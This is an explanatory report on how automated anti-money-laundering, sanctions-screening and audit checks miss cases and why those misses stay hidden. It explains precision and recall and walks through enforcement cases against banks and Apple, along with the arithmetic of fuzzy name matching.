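# AI in regulatory compliance checks: missed cases and how to measure them

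## How automated compliance checks work and why misses stay hidden

Automated compliance checks use software to search business records for things that the law forbids or that a firm must legally report. Banks and payment firms run them on customers' payments to find signs of money laundering and to stop money reaching sanctioned people and organisations. Auditors run them on company accounts to find wrong or fraudulent entries. Many apply fixed rules, such as "raise an alert when a customer's cash deposits pass $10,000 in a day". Others use machine learning, in which software learns from past cases how to score new ones, and firms have also begun to try large language models.

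An automated check can fail by raising an alert on a legitimate payment or by letting an illicit one through. Reviewers usually discover a false alarm within days because their job is to review alerts. Nobody reviews payments that raised no alert, so a miss (a case that the firm should have flagged or reported but did not) can stay undiscovered for years or forever. Regulators and bank boards would most like to know what share of true cases the system catches, but calculating that share requires a count of the cases nobody found.

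### The path of one payment

Suppose a furniture importer pays a $9,400 invoice from a supplier abroad through its US bank. The supplier may be genuine, or the invoice may be a cover for moving criminal money.

Before sending a payment, a bank uses sanctions screening software to compare the names and addresses in the payment message with official lists of sanctioned parties. The main US lists come from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) describes how screening systems often use "fuzzy" matching because the same name can reach a bank in many forms. The software scores how similar two strings of text are and raises an alert if the score is above a chosen threshold. A reviewer then evaluates the alert. If the match is true, the bank freezes the property, rejects the transaction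 or, where a licence or exemption covers it, lets it proceed, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026).

The sanctions filter finds no match for the importer's payment, so the payment goes out. Only then does transaction monitoring check for patterns that suggest money laundering or other crime. New York State's rule for the financial institutions it regulates, which Justia reproduces as it stood in March 2024, applies monitoring to transactions "after their execution" but requires sanctions filtering to stop prohibited ones. A monitoring alert therefore seldom prevents the payment that triggered it, and its purpose is to prompt a report to the authorities.

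Monitoring starts with a data feed. Typically, an automated job copies each payment from the bank's core records into the monitoring system, along with codes for its type, destination and parties. New York's rule requires firms to identify every source of relevant data and ensure that the data is transferred completely and accurately, because a payment that never reaches the monitoring system cannot raise an alert there, however good the detection rules are.

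The next step is the rule or model. The FFIEC, the council through which US federal bank regulators coordinate, publishes a manual for bank examiners. Its chapter *Suspicious Activity Reporting* distinguishes rule-based systems, which pass transactions through a series of filters, from adaptive ones, which compare a customer's activity with that customer's history or with similar customers. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at AI Sweden and two Swedish banks, reports that most monitoring is still rule-based. If the importer's bank has a rule for foreign transfers above $10,000, this payment does not trigger it. The examiners' manual gives a similar example for cash. A filter that reacts only to a daily total above $10,000 will miss customers who keep each deposit slightly below that amount, which is a common way to avoid the report that banks must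 file on large cash transactions.

Suppose the bank has a second rule that adds up foreign transfers over fifteen days, and the importer has sent five. An alert appears in a queue. A first reviewer compares the payments with what the bank knows about the customer, such as its trade and expected turnover, and either closes the alert or passes it on. An investigator then reads account histories, searches outside sources and recommends what to do. Finally, a manager or committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports.

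An illicit payment can be missed at any of these steps, and the step determines how much trace it leaves. If a reviewer closes an alert by mistake, the alert still exists and someone can reopen it, although the recorded reasons for closing it may be thin. According to the accounting firm KPMG's summary of guidance that US agencies issued in October 2025, the law does not require a firm to document a decision not to file a report. A payment that stayed below the threshold is one ordinary record among millions. A payment that the data feed left out is not in the monitoring system, so a later search there will not find it either.

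Audit follows much the same steps, but more slowly. The auditor obtains a company's ledger, software flags entries that break a rule or score as unusual, and a person asks for the invoice or contract behind each one. The auditor is looking for material misstatements, which are errors or fraud in the accounts large or important enough to matter to investors.

### The legal duties

*Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a federal rule in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting laws, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation that the bank knows of. Broker-dealers must meet the same standard. So must money services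 businesses such as money transmitters, but their minimum is generally $2,000. A bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify a report, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

Under the "reason to suspect" standard, a bank can breach its reporting duty even if nobody there suspected anything, provided the facts it had should have prompted suspicion. But the reporting deadline runs from detection, so when a bank overlooks a payment entirely, no deadline starts and its own systems show nothing overdue. FFIEC guidance acknowledges that no bank can in practice catch every illicit payment that passes through it, and directs examiners to focus mainly on the quality of the bank's process.

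Sanctions law is stricter. OFAC can in many cases impose a civil penalty on a US person who neither knew nor had reason to know that a transaction was forbidden. A sound compliance programme may reduce the penalty, but the transaction is still a violation. A company also generally counts as sanctioned if sanctioned owners hold 50 percent or more of it, even if it isn't on any sanctions list. Software that matches names perfectly against the lists could therefore still let forbidden payments through.

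The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, requires them in *AS 1000* (2024) to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The standard defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, so an auditor can meet every requirement and still miss a fraud.

A miss means something different in each setting because the duties differ. A later check can often establish whether a payee was under sanctions on a given day, since this is largely a question of fact. Deciding whether an auditor missed a material misstatement requires both facts and judgement about the misstatement's size and importance. In money laundering, a miss is a failure to suspect something that should have raised suspicion, and two competent investigators may disagree about whether it should have.

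### Precision, recall and prevalence

Any check that sorts cases into "alert" and "no alert" has four possible outcomes. An alert on a true case is a hit, or true positive (TP). An alert on an innocent case is a false alarm, or false positive (FP). Silence on a true case is a miss, or false negative (FN), and silence on an innocent case is a true negative (TN). Three measures follow from these counts:

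Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that turn out to be true cases.

Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all true cases that the system catches.

Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of everything checked that is a true case.

A hypothetical bank monitors 1,000,000 customers. In one year, its software raises alerts on 20,000 of them, and after review the bank files reports on 1,000. The example assumes that every reported customer is a true case and every closed alert is a false alarm.

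| | True case | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerted | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Not alerted | unknown | unknown | 980,000 |

Precision is 1,000 / 20,000, or 5%. The bank can work this out from its own files on any afternoon. It cannot compute recall, because the formula needs the number of true cases among the 980,000 customers whom nobody reviewed. The known figures fit very different realities:

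| True cases among the 980,000 | Precision | Recall | Prevalence | Customers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 0.1% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 20% | 0.5% | 97.7% |
| 9,000 | 5% | 10% | 1.0% | 97.2% |

Precision is the same in every row, so a bank that tracks only precision cannot tell which row it is in. The last column shows that a fourth measure, accuracy, can also mislead. True cases are so rare that the bank sorts at least 97% of its customers correctly even in the row where it misses nine launderers out of ten.

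There is a useful relation behind the table. The number of hits equals precision times the number of alerts, and it also equals recall times the number of true cases. Set the two equal, divide by the number of customers, and the result is

Recall = precision × alert rate / prevalence.

For the invented bank, the numerator is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, which the bank knows exactly. The only unknown in its recall is therefore prevalence, so anyone who claims to know one is also claiming to know the other. The direct way to find out is to review some of the 980,000 unflagged items.

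This bank counts customers, but it could equally count payments or dollars, and the choice affects the measured miss rate. A system that catches most guilty customers may still miss most of the illicit money if the few it overlooks move the largest sums.

### Suspicion is not proof

The example treats a report as a true case, but a real SAR shows only that a bank found something suspicious. Under the examiners' manual, banks do not have to investigate or confirm the underlying crime, which is a matter for law enforcement. The manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". Federal law also protects a bank from civil liability to the customer for filing, so a cautious bank has reason to report when in doubt.

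Some of the 1,000 reported customers will therefore have done nothing wrong, and some of the 19,000 closed alerts will have involved real criminals whose explanations satisfied the reviewer. Reports on innocent customers make precision look better than it is, and wrongly closed alerts hide misses among the cases already reviewed. Innocent customers can rarely correct the record, because the law forbids the bank to tell anyone involved that it has filed a report.

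To score its system, a firm needs ground truth, the correct answer for each case, but in money laundering it mostly has only opinions. Östman and colleagues explain that confirmed cases are scarce, SARs often contain unverified or subjective suspicion, and each bank sees only the part of the payment network that runs through its own accounts. The importer's bank can see $9,400 leave, but not whether the supplier's bank passes the money on to a third country an hour later. A machine-learning system trained on past reports therefore learns to reproduce what reviewers found suspicious among the cases they were shown, and the criminals whom the old rules never flagged enter the training data labeled as innocent customers.

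### Why false alarms are loud and misses quiet

Suppose a reviewer at the invented bank needs half an hour to close a false alarm. The 19,000 false alarms then take 9,500 hours a year, more than five people's full working time. The bank's managers hear about false alarms every day because the cost appears in the budget, the backlog appears in the weekly figures, and in sanctions screening, customers call to ask where their money is.

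When a fraud system misses a stolen card, the cardholder sees an unfamiliar charge and disputes it, which gives the card issuer a labelled miss within weeks. These labels are imperfect, since some people never read their statements and some dispute charges they did make, but the issuer gets them without having to look. Money laundering has no customer to report the miss, because the sender and the receiver both want the payment to go through, and the victim of the original crime usually has no idea which bank handled the money. Sanctions evasion is much the same. The victims of accounting fraud are investors, who find out only after the fraud is exposed.

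A silent failure causes a compliance check to miss cases without producing an error message, complaint or other signal to the firm. For example, a software upgrade at a bank might change the code for foreign transfers while the monitoring rule keeps searching for the old one. The rule would still run every night without crashing, but it would find nothing. The number of alerts would fall and the review team would clear its backlog, so the failure would look like an improvement to the bank's staff.

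Misses do eventually come to light, but indirectly. When police send a bank a subpoena about a customer, the bank should review that customer's account, according to the FFIEC manual, and may find activity it should have reported. Bank examiners find other misses. Under the examination procedures in FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, they sample accounts, read two or three months of statements, pick out unusual activity themselves and check whether the bank's system had detected it. Misses also surface when a whistleblower comes forward, or when a regulator's criticism leads to a look-back, a review of old transactions to find what the bank missed. None of these methods gives a representative sample of misses. A subpoena, for example, reveals only a miss that the police had already traced from another source, so a bank that has received few subpoenas cannot conclude that it misses little.

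The delays can be long. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America covers conduct from January 2018 to July 2025 and became public in October 2026, more than eight years after the conduct began. The bank failed to report over $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). The order concerns the bank's whole anti-money-laundering programme rather than one piece of software, and officials may have known about parts of the problem well before they published it. Even so, the transactions from 2018 were of little use to an investigator by the time the order became public.

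### The pull towards fewer alerts

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the people who set it have good information only about the false alarms. Suppose the invented bank raises its threshold, and alerts fall from 20,000 to 10,000 while reports fall from 1,000 to 800. Precision rises from 5% to 8%, and the review team's work halves. Recall falls by a fifth, whatever it was before, because the number of true cases has not changed and the bank now catches 800 of them instead of 1,000. But the 200 lost cases are now among the customers nobody reviews, and the bank could explain the fall in reports by assuming there was less crime that year.

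Cutting alerts can be reasonable. Reviewers who face a constant stream of false alarms get careless, and a rule that has produced thousands of alerts but never led to a report may be worth removing. But although a bank can measure precisely how many hours of review it saves, it can only guess how many more cases it misses.

In sanctions screening, the pressure to reduce false alarms at the risk of more misses is weaker and may even be reversed. Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve Board, who tested matching methods on constructed pairs of names and addresses, observe that fuzzy matching reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Banks probably accept this partly because they can be liable for sanctions violations they didn't know about. A bank that lets a sanctioned payment through cannot defend itself by saying that its threshold was reasonable, whereas it can always argue about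 whether it should have found a transaction suspicious.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) against U.S. Bank documents the pressure to limit alerts in unusual detail. The bank used a commercial monitoring package whose alerts came largely from 22 fixed rules. From at least 2009 until July 2014, it set the system to produce a certain number of alerts each month and capped the output of the six rules that generated the most. Another setting stopped a rule from raising a new alert on any account that had already had one in the previous 90 days, even if the earlier alert had ended in a SAR. A limited review of three rules in 2013 concluded that this setting alone had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. The bank imposed the caps because of staffing. In 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators, and an employee's notes record that the number of alerts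 worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". The examination procedures in the FFIEC manual warn against basing alert numbers on staffing, and guidance that the Federal Reserve published with other agencies in October 2025 ties monitoring settings to each institution's risk.

U.S. Bank initially had evidence of what its monitoring missed. From 2007 its staff did below-the-line testing, in which investigators reviewed a sample of cases from just under the alert threshold. If a threshold is well placed, most of these cases should be innocent. In November 2011 the staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of half of the transactions reviewed this way had led to a SAR. That proportion cannot hold for everything the system left unflagged, since the sample came from the most suspicious edge of it, but it was ample reason to change the threshold, and some employees wanted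 to. In April 2012 the bank instead stopped the testing, losing its one regular source of information about what the caps were missing. A later look-back, limited largely to six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, traced 1,528 late SARs to the suppressed alerts, covering more than $318 million of suspicious activity.

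## What enforcement cases reveal about undetected failures

For a few years, U.S. Bank's staff ran tests that showed them what their alert caps were missing. Other firms often had no such test, and some learned of a gap only when a regulator asked about it. Enforcement orders are the most detailed public evidence of how these failures happen, because regulators can demand internal emails, system settings and test results that firms would not otherwise publish. Nearly all the cases below concern rule-based systems.

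### Payments that the monitoring system never received

UBS Financial Services, the US brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS, failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency wires, worth over $10.5 billion, between January 2019 and June 2023. The firm admitted these figures in a 2026 consent order in which FinCEN fined it $125 million. Other official counts are lower, with "over 50,000" wires in FinCEN's press release and more than 60,000 from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers.

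Since 2004, UBS's monitoring software had failed to record the other party to some wires, or that party's country, and FinCEN fined the firm $14.5 million in December 2018 partly for that reason. UBS promised a new system by mid-2019 but did not switch it on until March 2021. In the meantime, staff checked wires from commodities accounts by manually copying data from four systems into an Excel file, once a quarter at best. Code in the file was supposed to flag any household whose wires passed $300,000 in a month, but it undercounted the totals for about two years, and hundreds of transactions raised no alert.

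Staff discovered the undercounting in late 2020 but did not immediately check how much they had missed. After FINRA asked about it, the firm carried out a look-back, which led to no suspicious activity reports. FinCEN examined the files and found that the investigators had left obvious questions unanswered. In one case, the alert had been escalated mainly because nobody knew who had originated the wires, and the investigator closed it without finding out. A look-back relies on human judgement, as the original review did, so one that finds no misses may have been done poorly.

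The new system also had faults. UBS connected it to a partial data feed instead of the complete end-of-day one. The payments team changed the label on certain wires from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", and those wires stopped reaching the monitoring system. The other party's details were in a separate database, and the logic for matching them to the right wire could fail because of a minor discrepancy such as a rounded exchange rate. The system also had no exception queue, a list of items that software could not process, so nobody received a warning about these problems.

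When UBS first measured the gap in early 2022, using one month of data, it found that more than 5% of foreign-currency wires had never entered the system and that roughly another 12% lacked some information about the other party. FINRA reports that the system omitted about 33% of foreign-currency wires among retail accounts approved for a certain kind of currency trading. The two measurements may cover different periods, but they suggest that a modest average rate of missed wires can hide a much higher one in a single product.

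UBS produced monthly reports on the new model's performance, none of which showed a problem. No group at the firm was responsible for reconciliation, which means tracing the data back to the original payment records, so the reports could look normal even when wires were missing. FINRA discovered in a routine examination that the firm had not fixed the 2018 problem, and FinCEN's questions led UBS to start repairing the data around May 2022.

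A consultant's retrospective review then produced late reports on thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $250 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as quoted in Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*. That is about 2.4% of the $10.5 billion. The share may rise because FinCEN has ordered a further look-back, but most of the money that escaped monitoring was probably legitimate. Headline figures in such cases measure how much the firm failed to check, which is usually far more than the value of the suspicious transactions it missed. The nominal penalties came to $173 million, including those in related orders from FINRA, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

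TD Bank's gap was far larger, and some of its managers knew about it. The Department of Justice states in *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* that the bank intentionally left several transaction types out of its automated monitoring, including most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries payroll and bill payments. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. FinCEN puts the share at over 80%, but its figure counts only the affected transaction types and covers a longer period, from at least 2012.

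The gap began in 2008, when TD installed its monitoring software with the vendor's "off-the-shelf" rules and did not ask whether they suited its own products. The software lacked the transaction codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH transfers. Within a few years the bank had found deficiencies in coverage, and by 2017 the officer responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance knew that the system did not cover checks. But TD froze its monitoring rules from late 2016 to 2019 while it upgraded the software, and again when it decided to replace the software. Managers were also under pressure to keep spending flat.

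The Department of Justice found that three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023, one with the help of five employees. FinCEN counted about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank should have reported but did not. That is less than 0.01% of the $18.3 trillion, but it includes only the transactions investigators identified. According to Compliance Week, law enforcement officials discovered the bank's role while investigating a Mexican drug cartel. TD pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a total of about $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations*, 2024).

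### Monitoring aimed at the wrong products

A compliance check can go wrong before anyone chooses a data feed, as it did at American Express National Bank. Banks are supposed to start with a risk assessment, which identifies the products criminals are most likely to abuse, and design their monitoring around it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that the bank had focused on its relatively small deposit-account business and paid too little attention to its main business, credit and charge cards.

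American Express National Bank failed to properly identify and report about $13 billion of suspected trade-based money laundering over the past decade, according to *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). Trade-based laundering disguises the movement of criminal money as payment for goods. The $350 million fine, announced in October 2026, covers weak training, too few expert staff and poor independent testing, as well as problems with the risk assessment.

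This type of failure differs from the one at UBS. The UBS system was supposed to receive all foreign-currency wires, and a comparison with the payment records would have exposed the gap. A bank that assesses its risks badly can pass that test, because every payment it planned to monitor arrives and every rule it planned to run works, so someone has to question the plan itself to find the failure.

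### Incomplete lists and changed codes

A check can also receive every payment and still search for the wrong thing. In January 2023, the British online bank Starling learned that since 2017 its software had screened customers against only a fraction of the official list of people under financial sanctions. In that time, the bank had grown from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, fined Starling £29 million in 2024, partly for this and partly because the bank had kept opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing to stop.

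A filter with most of the list missing behaves like one that is working well. It still raises alerts on the names it has and lets other customers through, as it should for nearly all of them. The firm can discover the fault by comparing its copy of the list with the official one, or by entering a sanctioned name and checking for an alert. Neither test is enough to show that the software can handle variations in a name. Apple's screening failed to do so even though it had the right list.

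Bank of America had a milder version of Starling's problem. It was slow to add newly sanctioned parties to its watchlists. *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* gives this as one of several causes of 475 apparent sanctions violations. In other cases, poorly calibrated alerts allowed people under sanctions to make payments and withdraw funds. The bank settled with OFAC for $11.6 million. OFAC determined that the bank had not voluntarily disclosed most of the violations.

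Australian banks must report every cash deposit of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency. In November 2012 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a new transaction code for some deposits at its cash machines, but the program that generated the reports did not look for it. The bank traced the fault in 2015, after AUSTRAC asked about missing reports. By then it had failed to report 53,506 deposits, worth about A$625 million, on time.

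The duty to report depends only on the amount deposited, not on suspicion, so anyone with the deposit records can count the missed reports exactly. According to AUSTRAC, the bank missed about 95% of the reportable deposits made through those machines in the period, so the reporting program's recall was about 5% for nearly three years. In 2018 the bank paid a penalty of A$700 million, which also covered failures in its transaction monitoring and late reports on suspicious customers.

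### Alerts closed too early and cases found by outsiders

Community Federal Savings Bank in New York used software to decide which alerts a person should review. The OCC found faults in the system's "logic, data, and methodology." The system automatically closed a very high percentage of the alerts it received, including alerts that it should have passed on. In May 2026, the OCC announced a consent order requiring the bank to correct its practices (OCC, 2026).

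Software that wrongly closes an alert makes the same kind of mistake a human reviewer can make, but it can repeat that mistake thousands of times. Because the closed alerts stay on file, a bank can sample them to estimate how many it should have escalated.

People also ignored signals the software produced. In 2020, a TD Bank report on the customers who handled the most cash listed a supposed clothing company that was moving $8 million to $20 million a quarter, while many cash businesses were shrinking because of the pandemic. An analyst highlighted the company, but FinCEN found that the compliance officer's only comment on the report was a request to receive it quarterly instead of monthly. Prosecutors later indicted a man associated with the company for his part in a money-laundering network.

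Treasury investigators found that Bank of America depended heavily on law enforcement inquiries and warnings from other financial institutions, instead of its own systems, to identify suspicious customers, according to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*. In December 2024, the OCC cited a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds in the bank's transaction monitoring system, and Treasury's October 2026 announcement describes trillions of dollars in transactions that the bank did not monitor properly. Even when the bank had suspicious transactions to review, it sometimes left them uninvestigated for long periods.

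Treasury's penalties came to $1.21 billion. This is less than the sum of the separately announced penalties because FinCEN credited the OCC's $750 million fine against its own $1.2 billion penalty (MLex, *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*).

Counting cases that outsiders brought to a bank's attention can make its monitoring system look better than it is. Suppose a bank files 1,000 reports in a year, and 400 of them began with a subpoena or a call from another bank. Its software found the other 600 cases and missed at least these 400, but a manager who sees only the total will credit the software with all 1,000. Banks that want to know what their systems catch therefore have to record what prompted each report.

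An outside tip may also uncover very little of the activity behind it. From 2018 to 2023, TD Bank processed more than 3,000 transactions, worth over $300 million, for a Ponzi scheme. It filed no reports on the scheme until law enforcement inquired in 2021, and FinCEN found that the reports it then filed covered only about 1% of the suspicious activity. The bank reported about 98% of the transactions only in 2024. Nearly half of them were checks or check deposits, which TD did not monitor, but these were worth only a little over $40 million, so the lack of check monitoring cannot explain all of the missed activity.

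### The bias towards discovered failures

The table lists the cases that ended in a fine. Each fine covers all the violations in the case, so dividing it by the number of missed payments would not give the fine for one missed payment.

| Firm | Where the check broke | How long | Who found the failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS Financial Services | Data feed | 2004 to 2023 | FINRA and FinCEN | $173 million (nominal) |
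| TD Bank | Transaction types left out | At least 2012 to 2024 | Some managers knew; law enforcement exposed it | $3.1 billion |
| American Express | Risk assessment | About ten years | OCC | $350 million |
| Starling | Sanctions list | 2017 to 2023 | The bank | £29 million |
| Commonwealth Bank | Transaction code | 2012 to 2015 | The bank, after AUSTRAC's query | A$700 million |
| Bank of America | Thresholds and investigations | 2018 to 2025 | OCC and Treasury | $1.21 billion |

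All of these failures lasted for years, and outsiders exposed or prompted the discovery of most of them. However, these cases cannot show how long silent failures usually last or how often banks find their own, because a failure enters the public record only if somebody discovers it and a regulator acts on it and publishes the result.

The selection especially distorts how long failures seem to last. Suppose 200 banks each have a silent failure. If nobody intervened, half of the failures would last one year and half would last ten. Each year, regulators have a 5% chance of finding each failure that still exists. They will find about 5 of the short failures and 40 of the long ones. Someone who read the 45 resulting orders would think that nearly nine in ten silent failures last a decade, when the true proportion is half.

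Banks appear unable to find their own failures partly for a similar reason. A bank that notices a broken data feed after two weeks, repairs it and files a few late reports is unlikely to receive a large public fine. Self-discovered failures sometimes appear in the record, as in the Starling case, but probably much less often than they occur.

The mix of causes in published cases is also an unreliable guide to how common each cause is. A regulator can prove that a wire never reached the monitoring system by comparing two databases. Proving that a threshold was slightly too high, or that a reasonable investigator would have suspected a customer whose alert the bank closed, is much harder. Missing data may therefore dominate the published cases partly because it is the easiest failure to document. Regulators also have reason to concentrate on large banks and repeat offenders, and UBS was a repeat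 offender that was part of a very large bank.

The cases also don't give even a rough failure rate. If six firms were fined, the number with serious gaps could be ten or a thousand, and the number without gaps is also unknown. To estimate the rate, someone would have to examine a random sample of firms, including ones nobody suspects.

The cases do prove that a large, closely regulated firm can run a monitoring system for more than a year without noticing that it omits a material share of payments. Routine performance reports and internal audits can also miss the omission, as they did at UBS, where a 2020 audit report wrongly concluded that the firm had adequate substitute controls. Even one such case, however unusual, shows that an absence of reported problems does not prove a system is working.

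### The absence of machine-learning cases

No regulator appears to have published a penalty based on a case missed by a machine-learning or language model. TD Bank used a vendor's fixed rules. UBS's new system applied scenarios such as payments to high-risk countries, round-dollar amounts and activity in dormant accounts. A problem with a list caused Starling's failure, and a problem with a code caused Commonwealth Bank's.

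The triage system at Community Federal is the nearest candidate for a trained model, but the OCC's description would also fit fixed rules. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*, which concerns a separate case about the brokerage arm's threshold, reports that Bank of America's software gave groups of alerts a numeric risk score. That doesn't show whether the software used a trained model, since software can add up points under fixed rules without learning from data.

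This absence is weak evidence that machine learning misses less. UBS switched on its faulty system in March 2021, and FinCEN issued its order more than five years later. At that pace, a failure in a language model that a bank began using in 2025 would become public around 2030. Regulators may also describe a failure as poor testing or inadequate controls without naming the kind of model the bank used.

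Many of the documented faults would affect a machine learning model just as badly. Even the most capable model would have missed the UBS wires that never reached it, and it could not have matched a customer to a name missing from Starling's list. Other faults are specific to machine learning. For example, a model trained on old alerts can learn to miss the same criminals the old rules missed. No enforcement case so far shows how long such faults last or who notices them.

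## Sanctions screening: matching names against a list

Governments publish the names that sanctions screening has to look for, but a customer's name may be spelled differently from the one on the list. A man listed as Abd al-Rahman may open an account at a Turkish bank as Abdurrahman, and screening software has to match the two without raising an alert on everyone with a similar name. A bank can therefore miss sanctioned people even if it has a complete copy of the list, which Starling lacked.

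### From a customer's name to an alert

The software first cleans the names by putting them in lower case, stripping punctuation and extra spaces, and replacing common abbreviations with full words, so that "Ltd." becomes "limited". Cleaning can introduce errors. Allen and Hatfield point out that a rule turning "st" into "street" will also rewrite St. Mary's Lane.

Next, the software narrows down the candidates, a step engineers call blocking. Comparing a million customers with a list of 10,000 names would take ten billion comparisons, so the software uses an index to pick out the list entries that have something in common with each customer. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes the index behind OpenSanctions, a database that merges public sanctions lists. This index looks for shared runs of letters in names and for shared identifiers such as passport numbers.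 The software never scores a pair that the index does not pick out.

Each remaining pair receives a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100, often based on other details as well as the name. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (Kim and Yang, 2024) reports that Dutch banks commonly give the name 70% of the weight and the date and place of birth 15% each. Such weights can also cause misses. In Kim and Yang's main test, an organisation's name counted for 80% and its country for 20%, so a perfect name match with the wrong country would score 80, below their threshold of 87.5.

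A pair that reaches the threshold goes to a reviewer, but a true match can fall just short. In one of Kim and Yang's pilot runs, the listed name "Roshan Shirkat" scored 89.79 against a threshold of 90, so the program missed it. Their main test used 500 invented customers, 50 of them copied from real sanctions lists. A basic program with fixed weights missed six of the 50. A version that used language-processing software to set the weights missed none but raised more false alarms.

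### Two measures of similarity

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A common way to convert it into a similarity is

Similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer string.

This measure can score two versions of one bank's name lower than the names of two different banks. Shortening "Havin Bank Limited", a name from Allen and Hatfield's test data, to "Havin Bank Ltd" deletes four of its 18 characters, so the two versions score only 78%. "Havin Bank" and "Haven Bank" could be different banks, but their names differ by one character in ten and score 90%.

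Jaro-Winkler similarity instead counts the characters that two strings share at roughly the same position. If the strings have lengths a and b and share m characters, and t is half the number of shared characters that come in a different order, then

Jaro = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3.

Winkler's adjustment gives extra credit for a shared beginning, because people make fewer mistakes at the start of a name. With p identical opening characters, counting at most four,

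Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × p × (1 − Jaro).

Neither measure works well when the words in a name are in a different order. Token methods address this by splitting names into words and, for example, sorting the words alphabetically before comparing the names.

### Apple and the missing full stops

On 24 February 2015, OFAC sanctioned SIS, a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, as drug traffickers. Apple screened its app developers against the new names that day but missed SIS. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019*, Apple blamed its screening tool, which had failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. "D.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

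Turning "SIS doo" into "SIS D.O.O." means changing the case of three letters and inserting three full stops. Those six edits over ten characters give a similarity of 40%. The Jaro-Winkler similarity is higher, at 79%, because the first four characters agree, but it is still just below a threshold of 80%. After the software converts both names to lower case and removes punctuation, each reads "sis doo" and the similarity is 100%.

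These figures illustrate the problem but do not reproduce the scores from Apple's tool, because OFAC did not publish the tool's scoring method. OFAC's notice also prints the listed name in capitals, as "SIS D.O.O.", which would give an edit similarity of 70%.

Apple had other chances to find the company. The address in Apple's records matched the one OFAC had published. The records also listed Stjepanovic's full name, but as an "account administrator", and Apple screened only people listed as "developers". In April 2015, SIS transferred some of its apps to a company incorporated a few days after the sanctions began, and in September it transferred the rest to another company. Apple did not screen either transfer.

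Apple identified SIS in February 2017, after improving its screening tool. It stopped paying the company that had taken over SIS's account but kept paying the other company for months. It made 47 payments in total for the blocked apps. Apple disclosed the apparent violations itself and settled for $466,912; the maximum penalty was over $74 million. It then reconfigured the tool to handle capital letters, spelling variations and national company suffixes. Testing the tool on a listed name with altered capitals and punctuation would have exposed the original fault in minutes.

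### Names from other alphabets

Cleaning was enough for SIS because the two versions contained the same letters in the same order. It does not help with Arabic or Russian names written in Latin letters, which often have several accepted spellings. After cleaning, "abd alrahman" and "abdurrahman" still differ by three edits over twelve characters, a similarity of 75%.

In February 2023, Bank of Scotland failed to match a new customer to the UK sanctions list. The customer opened an account at its Halifax division with a UK passport. The name on the passport differed from the listed name by two letters in the forename and one in the surname, and it left out a middle name. The bank was later fined by the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the UK Treasury that enforces financial sanctions. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) describes the letter changes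 as common equivalents in Russian-to-English translation.

The bank's sanctions filter raised no alert, but its separate screening for politically exposed persons, such as senior officials, matched the customer the next day. That screening used a commercial list that included the passport spelling, which the bank had not added to its sanctions filter. On 20 February, a reviewer found that the customer had been under sanctions but wrongly concluded that the UK had lifted them. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it four days later. OFSI fined the bank £160,000.

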